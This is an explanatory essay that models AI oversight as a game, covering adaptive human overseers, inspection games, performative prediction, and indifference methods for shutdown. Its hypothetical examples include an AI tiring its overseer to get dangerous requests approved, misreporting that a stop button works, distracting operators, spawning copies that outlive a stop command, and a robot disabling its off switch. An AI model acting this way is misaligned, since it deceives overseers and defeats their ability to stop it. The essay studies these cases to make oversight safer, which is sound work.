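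Suppose new users click on 40% of calm articles and 30% of angry ones. A week of angry articles raises the second figure to 70%, while a week of calm articles changes nothing. A predictor based only on users' original opinions gives 40% for calm articles and 30% for angry ones, so the system recommends calm articles. A predictor fitted to records from the end of the week gives 40% and 70%, so the system recommends angry ones.

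Suppose instead that a week of angry articles had put people off, so that they clicked on only 10% of them. The fitted predictor would give a 10% click rate for angry articles, and the system would recommend calm ones. Its policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, even though its reward never depends directly on any current user's changed opinions. The system is influencing people in a goal-directed way, by the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents*.

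In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the rule for how people's opinions change to the rule for predicting clicks, and another runs from there to the system's policy. If the predictor is based only on original opinions, the first arrow is absent. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, so although *Discovering Agents* accepts that Everitt and colleagues probably had the predictor based only on original opinions in mind, nobody could tell this from their diagram.

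The paper concludes that one can trust an incentive analysis based on the ordinary diagram only when no arrow enters the rule of any non-decision node. The recommender doesn't meet this condition, because an arrow enters the rule for predicted clicks.

An overseer's policy can also depend on the AI's policy when the overseer is modelled as a chance node. Suppose a modeller uses records of people who have used an AI for a year to estimate how often people approve its requests. The approval rate may be high because the AI has been reliable, or because it has asked so often that people have stopped reading the requests. In either case, the AI's policy has helped shape the overseer's policy, and an analysis that treats the overseer's policy as fixed could miss the AI's incentive to influence it.

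### Changes that only some players know about

As in the mouse example, the effect of a change depends on who learns of it in time to adapt. Hammond and colleagues show this in a game with several players, the job-market game, where half of the workers are hard-working and university costs a worker 1.5 on average.

Suppose someone forces a worker to attend university without telling the firm, so the firm keeps its old hiring rule. If that rule is to hire graduates, the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. But the game also has an equilibrium in which nobody attends and the firm would reject any graduate who applied. Under that rule, the worker gets −1.5.

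Suppose instead that the government announces a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. A degree now gives no information about a worker's temperament, so the firm's best response is to hire everyone. The worker gets 5 and has an even chance of paying for university, so their average payoff is 4.25. In a mechanised graph, the secret change acts on the lower layer, after the players have chosen their policies. The announced change acts on the upper layer, so its effects can spread from one policy to another.

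Hammond and colleagues' definitions cover changes that either all players or none know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends them to changes that only some players see, and shows how to arrange any set of such changes in stages. At each stage, the players who will learn of no further changes fix their policies. The next changes then take effect, and the better-informed players respond to them.

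The operator's broken button shows why this is useful. Suppose the AI can take a dangerous shortcut, which always sets off the light. The AI gains 5 if it finishes the shortcut and loses 1 if something stops it. The operator loses 1 by pressing the button or 2 by pulling the plug, and a finished shortcut does damage of 10. Before the button breaks, the operator would press it, so the AI avoids the shortcut.

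| Who knows that the button is broken | Operator's response to the light | AI's choice | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Presses the button | Avoids the shortcut | 0 |
| Only the operator | Pulls the plug | Avoids the shortcut | 0 |
| Both | Pulls the plug | Avoids the shortcut | 0 |
| Only the AI | Presses the button | Takes the shortcut | −11 |

The broken button does harm only when the AI alone knows about it. A model would leave out this case if everyone in it learned of every change, or if no one learned of any.

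False information fits the same framework. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives the example of two prisoners, Alice and Bob. Each serves two years if both betray each other and one year if both stay silent. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both stay silent. Bob still betrays her. Alice now has two equilibria to choose from, and if she stays silent half the time, their expected combined sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. The result is the same whether the offer is real but hidden from Bob or a lie told to Alice. An AI that falsely told its operator that the button worked would be doing something similar.

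### How real overseers change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence from Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

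Automatic approval clearly changes the user's rule, because requests the user would once have read now go through unread. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Anthropic notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. If so, they would interrupt more even if their rule for when to interrupt had stayed the same. Most interruptions are also unlike a shutdown command. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

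Part of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with Claude's behaviour. Since manual approval is the default, some people may have needed time to find the setting they wanted. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions. To find out whether the AI's policy changes the human's rule, an experimenter would need to give similar people AIs that behave differently.

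Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often an AI adviser was right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with the adviser. For the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

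Participants did change their rule for following the adviser. When the adviser disagreed with them, the share who adopted its answer rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. But on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 61% still followed the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a player can pick the opposite answer. A player who had worked out the policy of the adviser that was always wrong would almost never have followed its advice.

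Jones and colleagues report that, without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. So in these experiments, the AI's policy affected the human's rule only when people could see how its advice turned out.

The students who got feedback noticed that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but even they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations. A strategic overseer would need to tell these apart, because it should respond differently to an AI that makes random mistakes than to one that is trying to mislead it.

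Programmers may be better able than most overseers to check an AI's work, since they can run the code. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists code execution, grammar checking and fact-checking with citations among the uses of AI whose answers people can verify. Anthropic warns that the pattern in Claude Code may appear more slowly or take a different form where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a finding by Lu and Yin that people with little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an AI too much or too little.

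Telling people how an AI behaves doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended one of two answers, "over 21" or "under 21". Its "over 21" recommendations were right 73% of the time. People given information about its accuracy put this figure at 71% on average, compared with 65% for people who weren't. Yet both groups moved their own estimates towards the AI's recommendations by similar amounts. This is a problem for the shutdown-button test, in which the experimenter announces a change and assumes that a rational overseer will respond. An operator might repeat the announcement correctly and still press the button as before.

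An overseer's rules can also change for reasons other than a best response to the AI's policy. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. How closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent and the consequences of the action, as one would expect of a strategic overseer, but also on time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

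If an overseer tires because of the number of requests, the AI's policy affects the overseer's policy even though the overseer isn't responding strategically. An AI that asked about every trivial action could make its overseer less attentive and then get a dangerous request approved. Modelling the overseer as a fixed policy or as a perfectly rational player leaves out this kind of fatigue.

One could distinguish fatigue from justified trust by raising the stakes and telling the overseer. An overseer who approves because the agent has been reliable should start reading again when a request concerns a customer database instead of a test file, while one who approves by reflex may not. Asking overseers why they approve is less reliable. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described deliberately checking less when little was at stake, but some also recalled lapses they hadn't noticed at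 the time.

Experience can also teach people shortcuts that an AI could exploit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts work well with an honest agent, but they would fail with one that wrote a harmless plan and then did something else, until somebody noticed the difference. The paper also cites evidence that people trust a model more if it is more flattering, so a change in the AI's policy can make its overseer less careful without making the AI more reliable.

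### When the overseer is another AI

Some overseers are themselves AI systems. *Discovering Agents* compares a trained AI with a fixed policy to a thermostat. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. The thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its designers, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

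A monitor that no longer learns is also a fixed-policy overseer. Suppose its developers trained it to flag long, suspicious programs, and the AI it watches starts splitting its programs into short pieces. The monitor will keep missing them until the developers notice and retrain it. If they retrain it once a month, its rule is fixed within each month but can change between months in response to the AI's policy. A modeller studying what the AI could do in an afternoon can therefore treat the monitor as a chance node, but one studying a year of deployment has to include the developers.

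## Why is it circular to treat a responsive overseer as given?

If an overseer's rule depends on the AI's policy, a designer can't measure the rule first and choose the policy afterwards. The best policy depends on the rule, but the rule depends on which policy the designer chooses. Taking the rule as given therefore assumes part of the answer. In practice, the circle runs like this:

1. The designer estimates the overseer's rule from how the overseer treats the present AI.
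2. The designer works out which policy would earn the AI the most against that rule, and trains the AI to follow it.
3. The overseer sees the AI behaving differently and changes the rule.
4. The estimate is now wrong, and the new policy may no longer be the best one. If the designer estimates the rule again, the process returns to step 1.

The circularity causes problems when the overseer has to guess what the AI has done, but not when the overseer's best rule is the same for every AI, as in the off-switch game.

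### An inspection game

Suppose an AI can follow or ignore an instruction. Following it is worth 0 to the AI. Ignoring it is worth 1 if the human doesn't check and −3 if the human does. Checking is worth −1 to the human and prevents any harm, while an unchecked violation is worth −5. The human has to decide whether to check without knowing what the AI has done. Game theorists call this an inspection game and use it to study tax audits, policing and arms control.

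In the designer's logs, the human checked 10% of tasks. At that rate, ignoring instructions has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 for the AI, so it should always ignore them. But the human then loses 5 on each unchecked task and only 1 on each checked task, so the human starts checking every task.

| Human's checking rate | Value to the AI of ignoring | AI's best response | Human's best response to that |
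|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | Always ignore | Check everything |
| 100% | −3 | Always follow | Stop checking |
| 0% | 1 | Always ignore | Check everything |

After that, the last two rows repeat for ever.

Collecting more logs of the same kind would not have helped. With 100 past tasks, the estimate of 10% might be off by several percentage points, and with a million it would be off by less than a tenth of a point. But the estimate was already correct for the old AI, and the human checks the new one 100% of the time. To predict that, the designer would need to know how the human responds to AIs that behave differently, and logs from a single AI don't contain that information.

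The two policies can still be solved for together. If the human checks a share c of tasks, ignoring instructions is worth (1 − c) − 3c = 1 − 4c to the AI, which is zero when c is 1/4. If the AI ignores a share v of instructions, not checking lowers the human's payoff by 5v on average, which equals the payoff lost by checking when v is 1/5. Neither side can gain by changing its policy at these rates, and they are the game's only equilibrium. A modeller who put the correct checking rate of 1/4 into a chance node still couldn't derive the violation rate, because the AI would be indifferent between following and ignoring instructions, and only the human's payoffs fix the rate at 1/5.

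Suppose the designer raises the AI's loss when caught from 3 to 9. A fixed-policy model keeps the checking rate at 1/4, so ignoring an instruction is now worth 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, and the model predicts no violations. In the game, the human would notice that violations had stopped and would check less, until the checking rate fell to 1/10 and the AI became willing to ignore instructions again. In the new equilibrium, the human checks 1/10 of the time and the AI still ignores 1/5 of instructions. In the terms of *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), the first prediction is a partial effect, which holds the other side's behaviour constant, and the second is an equilibrium effect.

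The human is no better off with the heavier penalty. The average loss per task goes from 0.25 from checking and 0.75 from unchecked violations to 0.10 and 0.90, so the human does less work but suffers more harm. Halving the loss from each check, from 1 to 0.5, would reduce the equilibrium violation rate to 1/10.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

This result about penalties comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's work on crime. Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime treated the chance of being caught as given, so heavier punishment deterred criminals. Tsebelis modelled the police as players too, and found that heavier punishment led to less policing and the same amount of crime.

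In 1989, Tsebelis argued that decision theory suits problems in which the only opponent is nature, and that it gives wrong answers when the opponent is rational. He called modelling a rational opponent as nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who is at first alone. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Ordeshook objected that two players are too few for a model of crime and that the original argument contained technical errors, while Bianco objected that the two sides meet repeatedly.

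If the game is repeated, the two sides can make a deal in which one stops offending and the other stops inspecting. Tsebelis thought such deals plausible only in small towns, where a few police officers know the inhabitants. An AI and its overseer are more like the small town, because they may interact hundreds of times a day. With the numbers above, the AI averages 0 in equilibrium and would also get 0 by always complying, so it would need to gain something from a deal. For example, the human could stop checking and tolerate a violation on every tenth task. The human would then lose 0.5 per task instead of 1, and the AI would gain 0.1 instead of 0. The human would have to detect any further violations from the damage they did, and respond by returning to random checks.

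Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, raised two other objections. One was that the result fails if the enforcer moves first. Suppose the human commits to checking 26% of tasks, and the AI knows this. Ignoring instructions is then worth −0.04 to the AI, so it follows them. The human loses only 0.26 per task instead of 1. With the heavier penalty, checking 11% of tasks is enough, so the penalty helps the human in this case.

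This human follows a fixed rule, so a chance node models them accurately. But they chose the rule by predicting how the AI would respond to it, and they have to keep to it even though every check lowers their payoff by 1 and finds nothing. A system that randomly selects tasks to check might keep to the rule more reliably than a person would. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, analysed a version in which the inspector moves first and is committed to that move, and found that giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations.

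The second objection was that Tsebelis's result needs all-or-nothing choices and small changes in payoffs. Suppose instead that choices are graded. The AI chooses the size x of its departure from an instruction, and the human chooses the probability c of a check. The AI gains x − x²/2 from the departure and loses 3cx on average from being caught. The human loses 5x(1 − c) on average from unchecked departures and pays 7.5c² for checking. The best responses are x = 1 − 3c and c = x/3, which meet at x = 1/2 and c = 1/6. If the penalty triples, they meet at x = 1/4 and c = 1/12, so the size of the departure and the probability of a check both fall by half.

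Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, worked out what counts as a large change when choices are all-or-nothing. If the penalty is so light that the AI gains from a violation even when caught, the AI ignores every instruction and the human checks every task. In the running example, violations fall from 100% to 20% once the penalty is high enough that the AI loses by being caught, and raising it further leaves them at 20%.

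Franckx also points out that the result assumes the enforcer gets nothing from the penalty itself. If the human in the example received whatever the AI lost when caught, checking would be worthwhile at a lower violation rate. The equilibrium rate would be 1/8 with a penalty of 3 and 1/14 with a penalty of 9.

These objections limit the claim that penalties don't affect violations, but they don't justify the fixed-policy model, which predicts in all these cases that the human will keep checking at the old rate.

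### What people do in inspection games

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could each pay to inspect one potential thief. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and an inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. Everyone played 30 rounds, 15 with a penalty of 6 points for thieves who were caught and 15 with a penalty of 25. The lighter penalty came first in one experiment and second in the other.

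In equilibrium, people should steal half the time whatever the penalty. The observed figures here run from the lowest to the highest rate in the middle half of rounds, across both experiments:

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspection by much less than the game predicts. It also reduced theft, which the game predicts would stay the same. A fixed-policy model also fits the results poorly. If inspection had stayed at around 55%, a theft under the heavy penalty would have been worth 5 − 0.55 × 25 = −8.75 points on average, so nobody should have stolen anything, but people stole in a third to a half of cases.

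People also were not choosing best responses to what the other side was doing. Under the heavy penalty, inspection was common enough to make theft unprofitable on average, but they kept stealing. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half random noise. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, concluded that people react to each other in these games but learn slowly.

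*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations, and in the experiment they did. So a designer can't assume that penalties are useless against a strategic AI, or that an overseer will check less by exactly the amount the equilibrium implies. The safest conclusion from the laboratory evidence is only that people check less when violations become less attractive.

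### The Lucas critique

Economists had encountered the same circularity in large statistical models of national economies. These models predicted next year's economy from this year's, the government's policy, and numbers estimated from past data. Governments used them to compare policies, for instance by asking how much unemployment would fall if they allowed more inflation.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the estimated numbers summarise decisions that depend on people's expectations about the future, including future policy. If the policy changes, so will the expectations, the decisions and the numbers. Lucas was explicit that the objection concerns how the economy's true structure differs before and after a policy change, not errors in the estimates. It would therefore hold even if the estimates were perfect.

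One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. People base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run, so they spend more of a pay rise if they think it will last. A statistician who measured spending when most pay rises were permanent would overestimate how much people would spend from a one-off tax rebate.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. They did so because forecasters kept refitting the equations to recent data and because people usually take time to adapt. But short-term accuracy is no evidence that a model can compare untried policies. Similarly, a designer who re-estimates an overseer's checking rate every week might predict next week's checks very well and still have no idea what the overseer would do with a different AI.

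### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a share-price forecast can help to bankrupt a company.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the data that people generate once it is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a piece of data Z. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average error on fixed data. Here the data depend on θ, so Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

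PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

This leads to two different goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model generates, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would generate itself.

An adaptation of their biased-coin example shows the difference. An AI forecasts how likely an overseer is to approve each of two equally common kinds of request, and the overseer sees the forecasts. If both forecasts are 50%, the overseer approves 70% of routine requests and 30% of unusual ones. For every 10 percentage points the AI raises or lowers a forecast, the approval rate for that kind of request rises or falls by 2 points.

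If a designer observes the 70% approval rate for routine requests and retrains the AI to forecast it, the rate rises to 74%. Forecasting 74% then raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the actual rate. By symmetry, the forecast for unusual requests settles at 25%. At this stable point, the average squared error is 0.1875.

The optimal forecasts are that the overseer will approve about 83% of routine requests and 17% of unusual ones. They are wrong, since the overseer then approves about 77% and 23%. But they lower the average squared error to 0.1833, because extreme forecasts make the overseer's behaviour more extreme and so easier to predict. An AI that minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to influence the overseer, while one that only retrained on the latest data would end up with honest forecasts in this example.

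"Optimal" here refers only to the error the designer chose to measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can be the worst possible one by that measure. Suppose the overseer has no leaning either way, and their probability of approving moves 60% as far from 50% as the forecast does. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is accurate and has an error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error, and a forecast of 100%, which produces an approval rate of 80%, has an error of 0.20. The overseer might well prefer the 50% forecast, even though its error is the highest.

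The human who commits to checking 26% of tasks in the inspection game also chooses an optimal point over a stable one. Checking that often isn't a best response to an obedient AI, but it gives the human the best result given how the AI responds.

Perdomo and colleagues avoid the circularity by assuming that people respond to each model in a fixed way, though their behavior may differ between models. Using the same model twice must therefore produce the same data. This assumption covers an overseer who always chooses a best response, but not one who has grown tired or suspicious since the last time, unless the designer includes that history in the model.

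### When does the loop settle?

In the forecasting example, each round of retraining reduced the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general convergence result, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives its exact condition. Let ε measure how far the data can shift when the model changes slightly, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the error can change. Retraining always converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, which roughly means that people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Outside this condition, convergence isn't guaranteed.

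The inspection game does not meet the condition because the human's best response jumps. The human should never check when the violation rate is 19% but always check when it is 21%. The AI's best response jumps in the same way, so if each side always responds to the other's latest policy, the two will never settle.

Players come closer to settling if they respond to the average of everything they have seen. Rauhut and Junker simulated thieves and inspectors who learned this way. Without random noise, the rates of theft and inspection swung up and down, but their averages over time were close to the equilibrium. A little noise made the swings much smaller.

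Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model, instead of only the latest, converges in a wider range of problems and can converge faster. This doesn't contradict the point about the designer's logs, because records of how a human treated several different AIs begin to show how the human's rule changes, whereas even a million records from one AI reveal only one rule.

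The loop also settles in potential games, where a player who gains by changing only their own policy raises a shared function Φ by the same amount. If the players take turns to improve their own payoffs, Φ rises each time, so they can never return to where they started. The inspection game can't have such a function because its players do return to where they started. In one cycle, the AI gains 1 by starting to ignore instructions, the human gains 4 by checking, the AI gains 3 by complying, and the human gains 1 by no longer checking. Φ would have to rise by 9 over the cycle, which is impossible because it must end at its original value.

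### The Oversight Game

In Overman and Bayati's game, the AI either acts alone ("plays") or asks, while the human either trusts or oversees. They propose designing oversight so that this is a potential game. The human can correct an action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. They chose this rule to study settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

In a potential game, the human's expected payoff from a given state is V_H = Φ + U_H, where U_H depends only on the AI's policy. The AI's payoff is V_AI = Φ + U_AI, where U_AI depends only on the human's policy. Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption, that U_H doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. They explain this by saying that asking is a burden on the AI, but the formal condition constrains the human's payoff, and it excludes humans who benefit from being asked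 in ways that Φ doesn't capture.

By the paper's first theorem, a switch from asking to playing can't harm the human if it benefits the AI, and these terms show why. The human's policy stays the same, so U_AI doesn't change, and the AI's gain must come from a rise in Φ. That rise also benefits the human, and U_H doesn't fall, by the ask-burden assumption.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ from a shared one by up to κ per step. A switch that benefits the AI can then reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before. This limit can be loose. If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.1, the limit is 40, nearly as much as the penalty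 for entering lava in their simulation.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small costs for asking and overseeing. If the two sides can avoid unsafe actions entirely, the safe pair of policies with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among safe policies, meaning that neither side can reduce that cost on its own without risking an unsafe action.

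Worse equilibria can exist outside the safe set. In the lava simulation, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. As with the warehouse robot and its operator, "always play" and "always trust" are best responses to each other, however large the penalty for an unsafe action. But this equilibrium is fragile, because when the next action is certain to be unsafe, asking is worthwhile once the chance that the human oversees exceeds 0.1/50, or 0.2%.

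Overman and Bayati's experiments test whether two learners find the good equilibrium. Each learner adjusts its policy in small steps from its own experience while the other does the same, so this is the circular dependence described at the start of this section, with gradual changes. In a potential game, their method is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, but not to any particular one.

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati put lava in three places on an efficient route that a simulated agent had learned to take across a grid. At first, the agent asked and the overseer oversaw about half the time, so each had many chances to learn that asking and overseeing worked together. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rates of asking and overseeing both settled at 28.2%. When asking and overseeing were penalized by different amounts, their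 rates diverged, but the unsafe moves still disappeared.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or payment services and the user's request leaves something important out. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving the amount or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of AI and human on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the results averaged:

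| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Both experiments simulated the human overseer. In the grid it was a table of probabilities, and in the tool-use scenarios it was a language model that trained alongside the AI on the same reward. These scenarios also guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, so the overseer never had to judge whether an action was safe. The results are good evidence that two learners with a shared reward can coordinate without communicating, but weak evidence about people, who were still far from equilibrium after 30 rounds in the Leipzig experiments. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

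## Can an AI be built to ignore its influence over the overseer?

A designer who can't stop an AI from influencing its overseer may still be able to stop the AI from benefiting. Similarly, employees who get a full day's pay even when the boss closes early have no financial reason to persuade the boss to stay open, though they may well be able to.

Building an AI to ignore its influence over the overseer is different from modelling the overseer as exogenous. The exogenous model assumes that the AI can't affect the overseer, and if that is false, a safety analysis that relies on it will leave out manipulation. A designer can instead accept that the AI affects the overseer, but reward it as though it didn't. This choice of objective can't be false, but it may not have the effect the designer wanted.

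### Utility indifference

Suppose an AI sends its operator a report on each job before starting work. In 40% of cases, the report reveals a problem and the operator tells the AI to stop. The AI gets a reward of 10 for a completed job and 0 for a stopped one, so its average is 6. If the AI distracted the operator, the operator would stop only 10% of jobs. Distracting the operator takes time, which would lower the reward for a completed job to 9, but the average would rise to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

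A fixed bonus for stopping is hard to set correctly. If the bonus is 5, the AI still does better by distracting the operator, and if the bonus is 12, it does best by provoking the operator into stopping every job.

Utility indifference adjusts the bonus according to what the AI has done. Carey and Everitt trace the method to work by Stuart Armstrong in 2010. Rᴺ is the AI's normal reward, and Rˢ is its reward after a stop command, such as 0 for stopping and −100 for carrying on. As before, H = 1 means "continue" and H = 0 means "stop".

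1. After "continue", the AI gets Rᴺ.
2. After "stop", it gets Rˢ plus a compensation f = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0].
3. Its expected reward is therefore P(H = 1) × E[Rᴺ | H = 1] + P(H = 0) × (E[Rˢ | H = 0] + f).
4. Substituting f cancels the Rˢ terms and leaves E[Rᴺ | H = 1].

The probability of a stop command no longer affects the value of either action. Sending the report is now worth 10 and distracting the operator 9, so the AI leaves the operator alone. Once the command arrives, the AI can no longer change the compensation, and Rˢ gives it a reason to obey.

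The AI originally had an instrumental control incentive on the command, H, because its first decision, D₁, affected H, and H affected its reward. Utility indifference removes the link from D₁ to H in the AI's calculation. The link still exists in the world, but the AI evaluates every first decision as if the command will be "continue", so it gains nothing by changing the command.

### Causal indifference

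An AI that always plans for "continue" has no reason to prepare for "stop". It won't use any resources to maintain a stop button that it expects never to be used. It may also create other programs that don't obey the operator.

Suppose the AI can start copies of itself that will finish the job whatever the operator says, and that this raises the value of the job to 12. After a stop command, the copies keep running and Rˢ is −100. This penalty doesn't deter the AI, because the compensation rises to 12 − (−100) = 112 and cancels it. The AI therefore starts the copies and can't obey the stop command when it comes.

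Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes this by having the AI maximise

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

The AI considers two cases, one where somebody sets the command to "continue" and one where somebody sets it to "stop", and adds the results. Its actions can't make either case count for more. Starting the copies is now worth 12 − 100 = −88.

| What the AI does first | Chance of a stop command | Value under the ordinary objective | Under utility indifference | Under causal indifference |
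|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the report | 40% | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Sends the report and distracts the operator | 10% | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sends the report and starts copies | 40% | 12 | 12 | −88 |
| Skips the report | 10% | 9.45 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, which counts a decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. Here the ignored path is again the one from D₁ to H.

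The two methods also differ in what the AI infers from a command. Under utility indifference, the AI takes "continue" as evidence that the operator saw nothing wrong. Under causal indifference, it treats the command as set from outside, so it learns nothing from it about what the operator wants. In *Two Problems with Causal Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, Taylor objects that this gives the AI "weird beliefs" about how the button relates to human intentions. For example, the AI might plan for a case in which the operator has seen a fire and keeps pressing a stop button that somehow registers "continue". It would then expect the operator to try to pull the plug, and might guard it.

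### Does indifference keep the human vigilant?

Both methods fail in the last row of the table. Writing the report takes effort, so skipping it raises the value of a completed job to 10.5. Without a report, the operator stops only 10% of jobs, roughly at random. The AI has no reason to keep the operator informed, but it isn't skipping the report to avoid being stopped, since it gains nothing from the missing stop commands.

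Suppose a sound job is worth 5 to the operator and a faulty one is worth −20. With reports, the operator averages 0.6 × 5 = 3 per job. Without them, the average is 0.9 × (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20) = −4.5. A vigilant operator would stop every job that came without a report, but this one lets 90% of them run.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces an AI that accepts shutdown, and is beneficial, under four conditions:

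- Every first decision that is best given a "continue" command leaves the human vigilant.
- After any such decision, the AI can still obey a stop command.
- Both commands remain possible whatever the AI does.
- Every policy the AI might follow is cautious.

Starting the copies violates the second condition, and skipping the report violates the first. Causal indifference guarantees obedience if some obedient policy exists and if, once the penalty for not stopping is large enough, the best policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. Its guarantee is also stronger, because it covers commands the human would never have given, while utility indifference ensures obedience only to commands the human actually gives.

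Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption about vigilance, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption. Making the AI's objective indifferent does not ensure vigilance, which depends on what the human notices and does. In their counterexample, the AI gets a small reward directly from manipulating the human, whatever the command is. Both kinds of indifferent AI manipulate the human and then obey. The human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when it is needed, and does worse on average than if the AI had shut down.

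### Learning under supervision

So far the designer has written out the AI's objective in full. Many systems instead learn by trial and error while a person watches and can interrupt them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied when such a system would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard method, needs only a small change.

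*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to a much wider class of overrides. The starting point is a Markov decision process, the usual model of trial-and-error learning, in which an agent chooses actions to move between states and collect rewards. In a *modified-action* Markov decision process, the action that takes place may not be the one the agent chose. A rule P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π.

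The rule P_A depends on the agent's whole policy π, not just on the action the agent was about to take. It can therefore represent a supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere, or inspects the neural network that produces its choices, before deciding whether to let it proceed. The supervisor resembles a strategic overseer in this respect, although P_A itself never changes.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor, but a supervisor halts it in the corridor half the time. The robot can first make a detour to disable the off switch, but the delay reduces its reward to 8. Going straight to the goal earns 5 on average and the detour earns 8, so a learner that compares the total rewards of whole attempts will learn to disable the switch.

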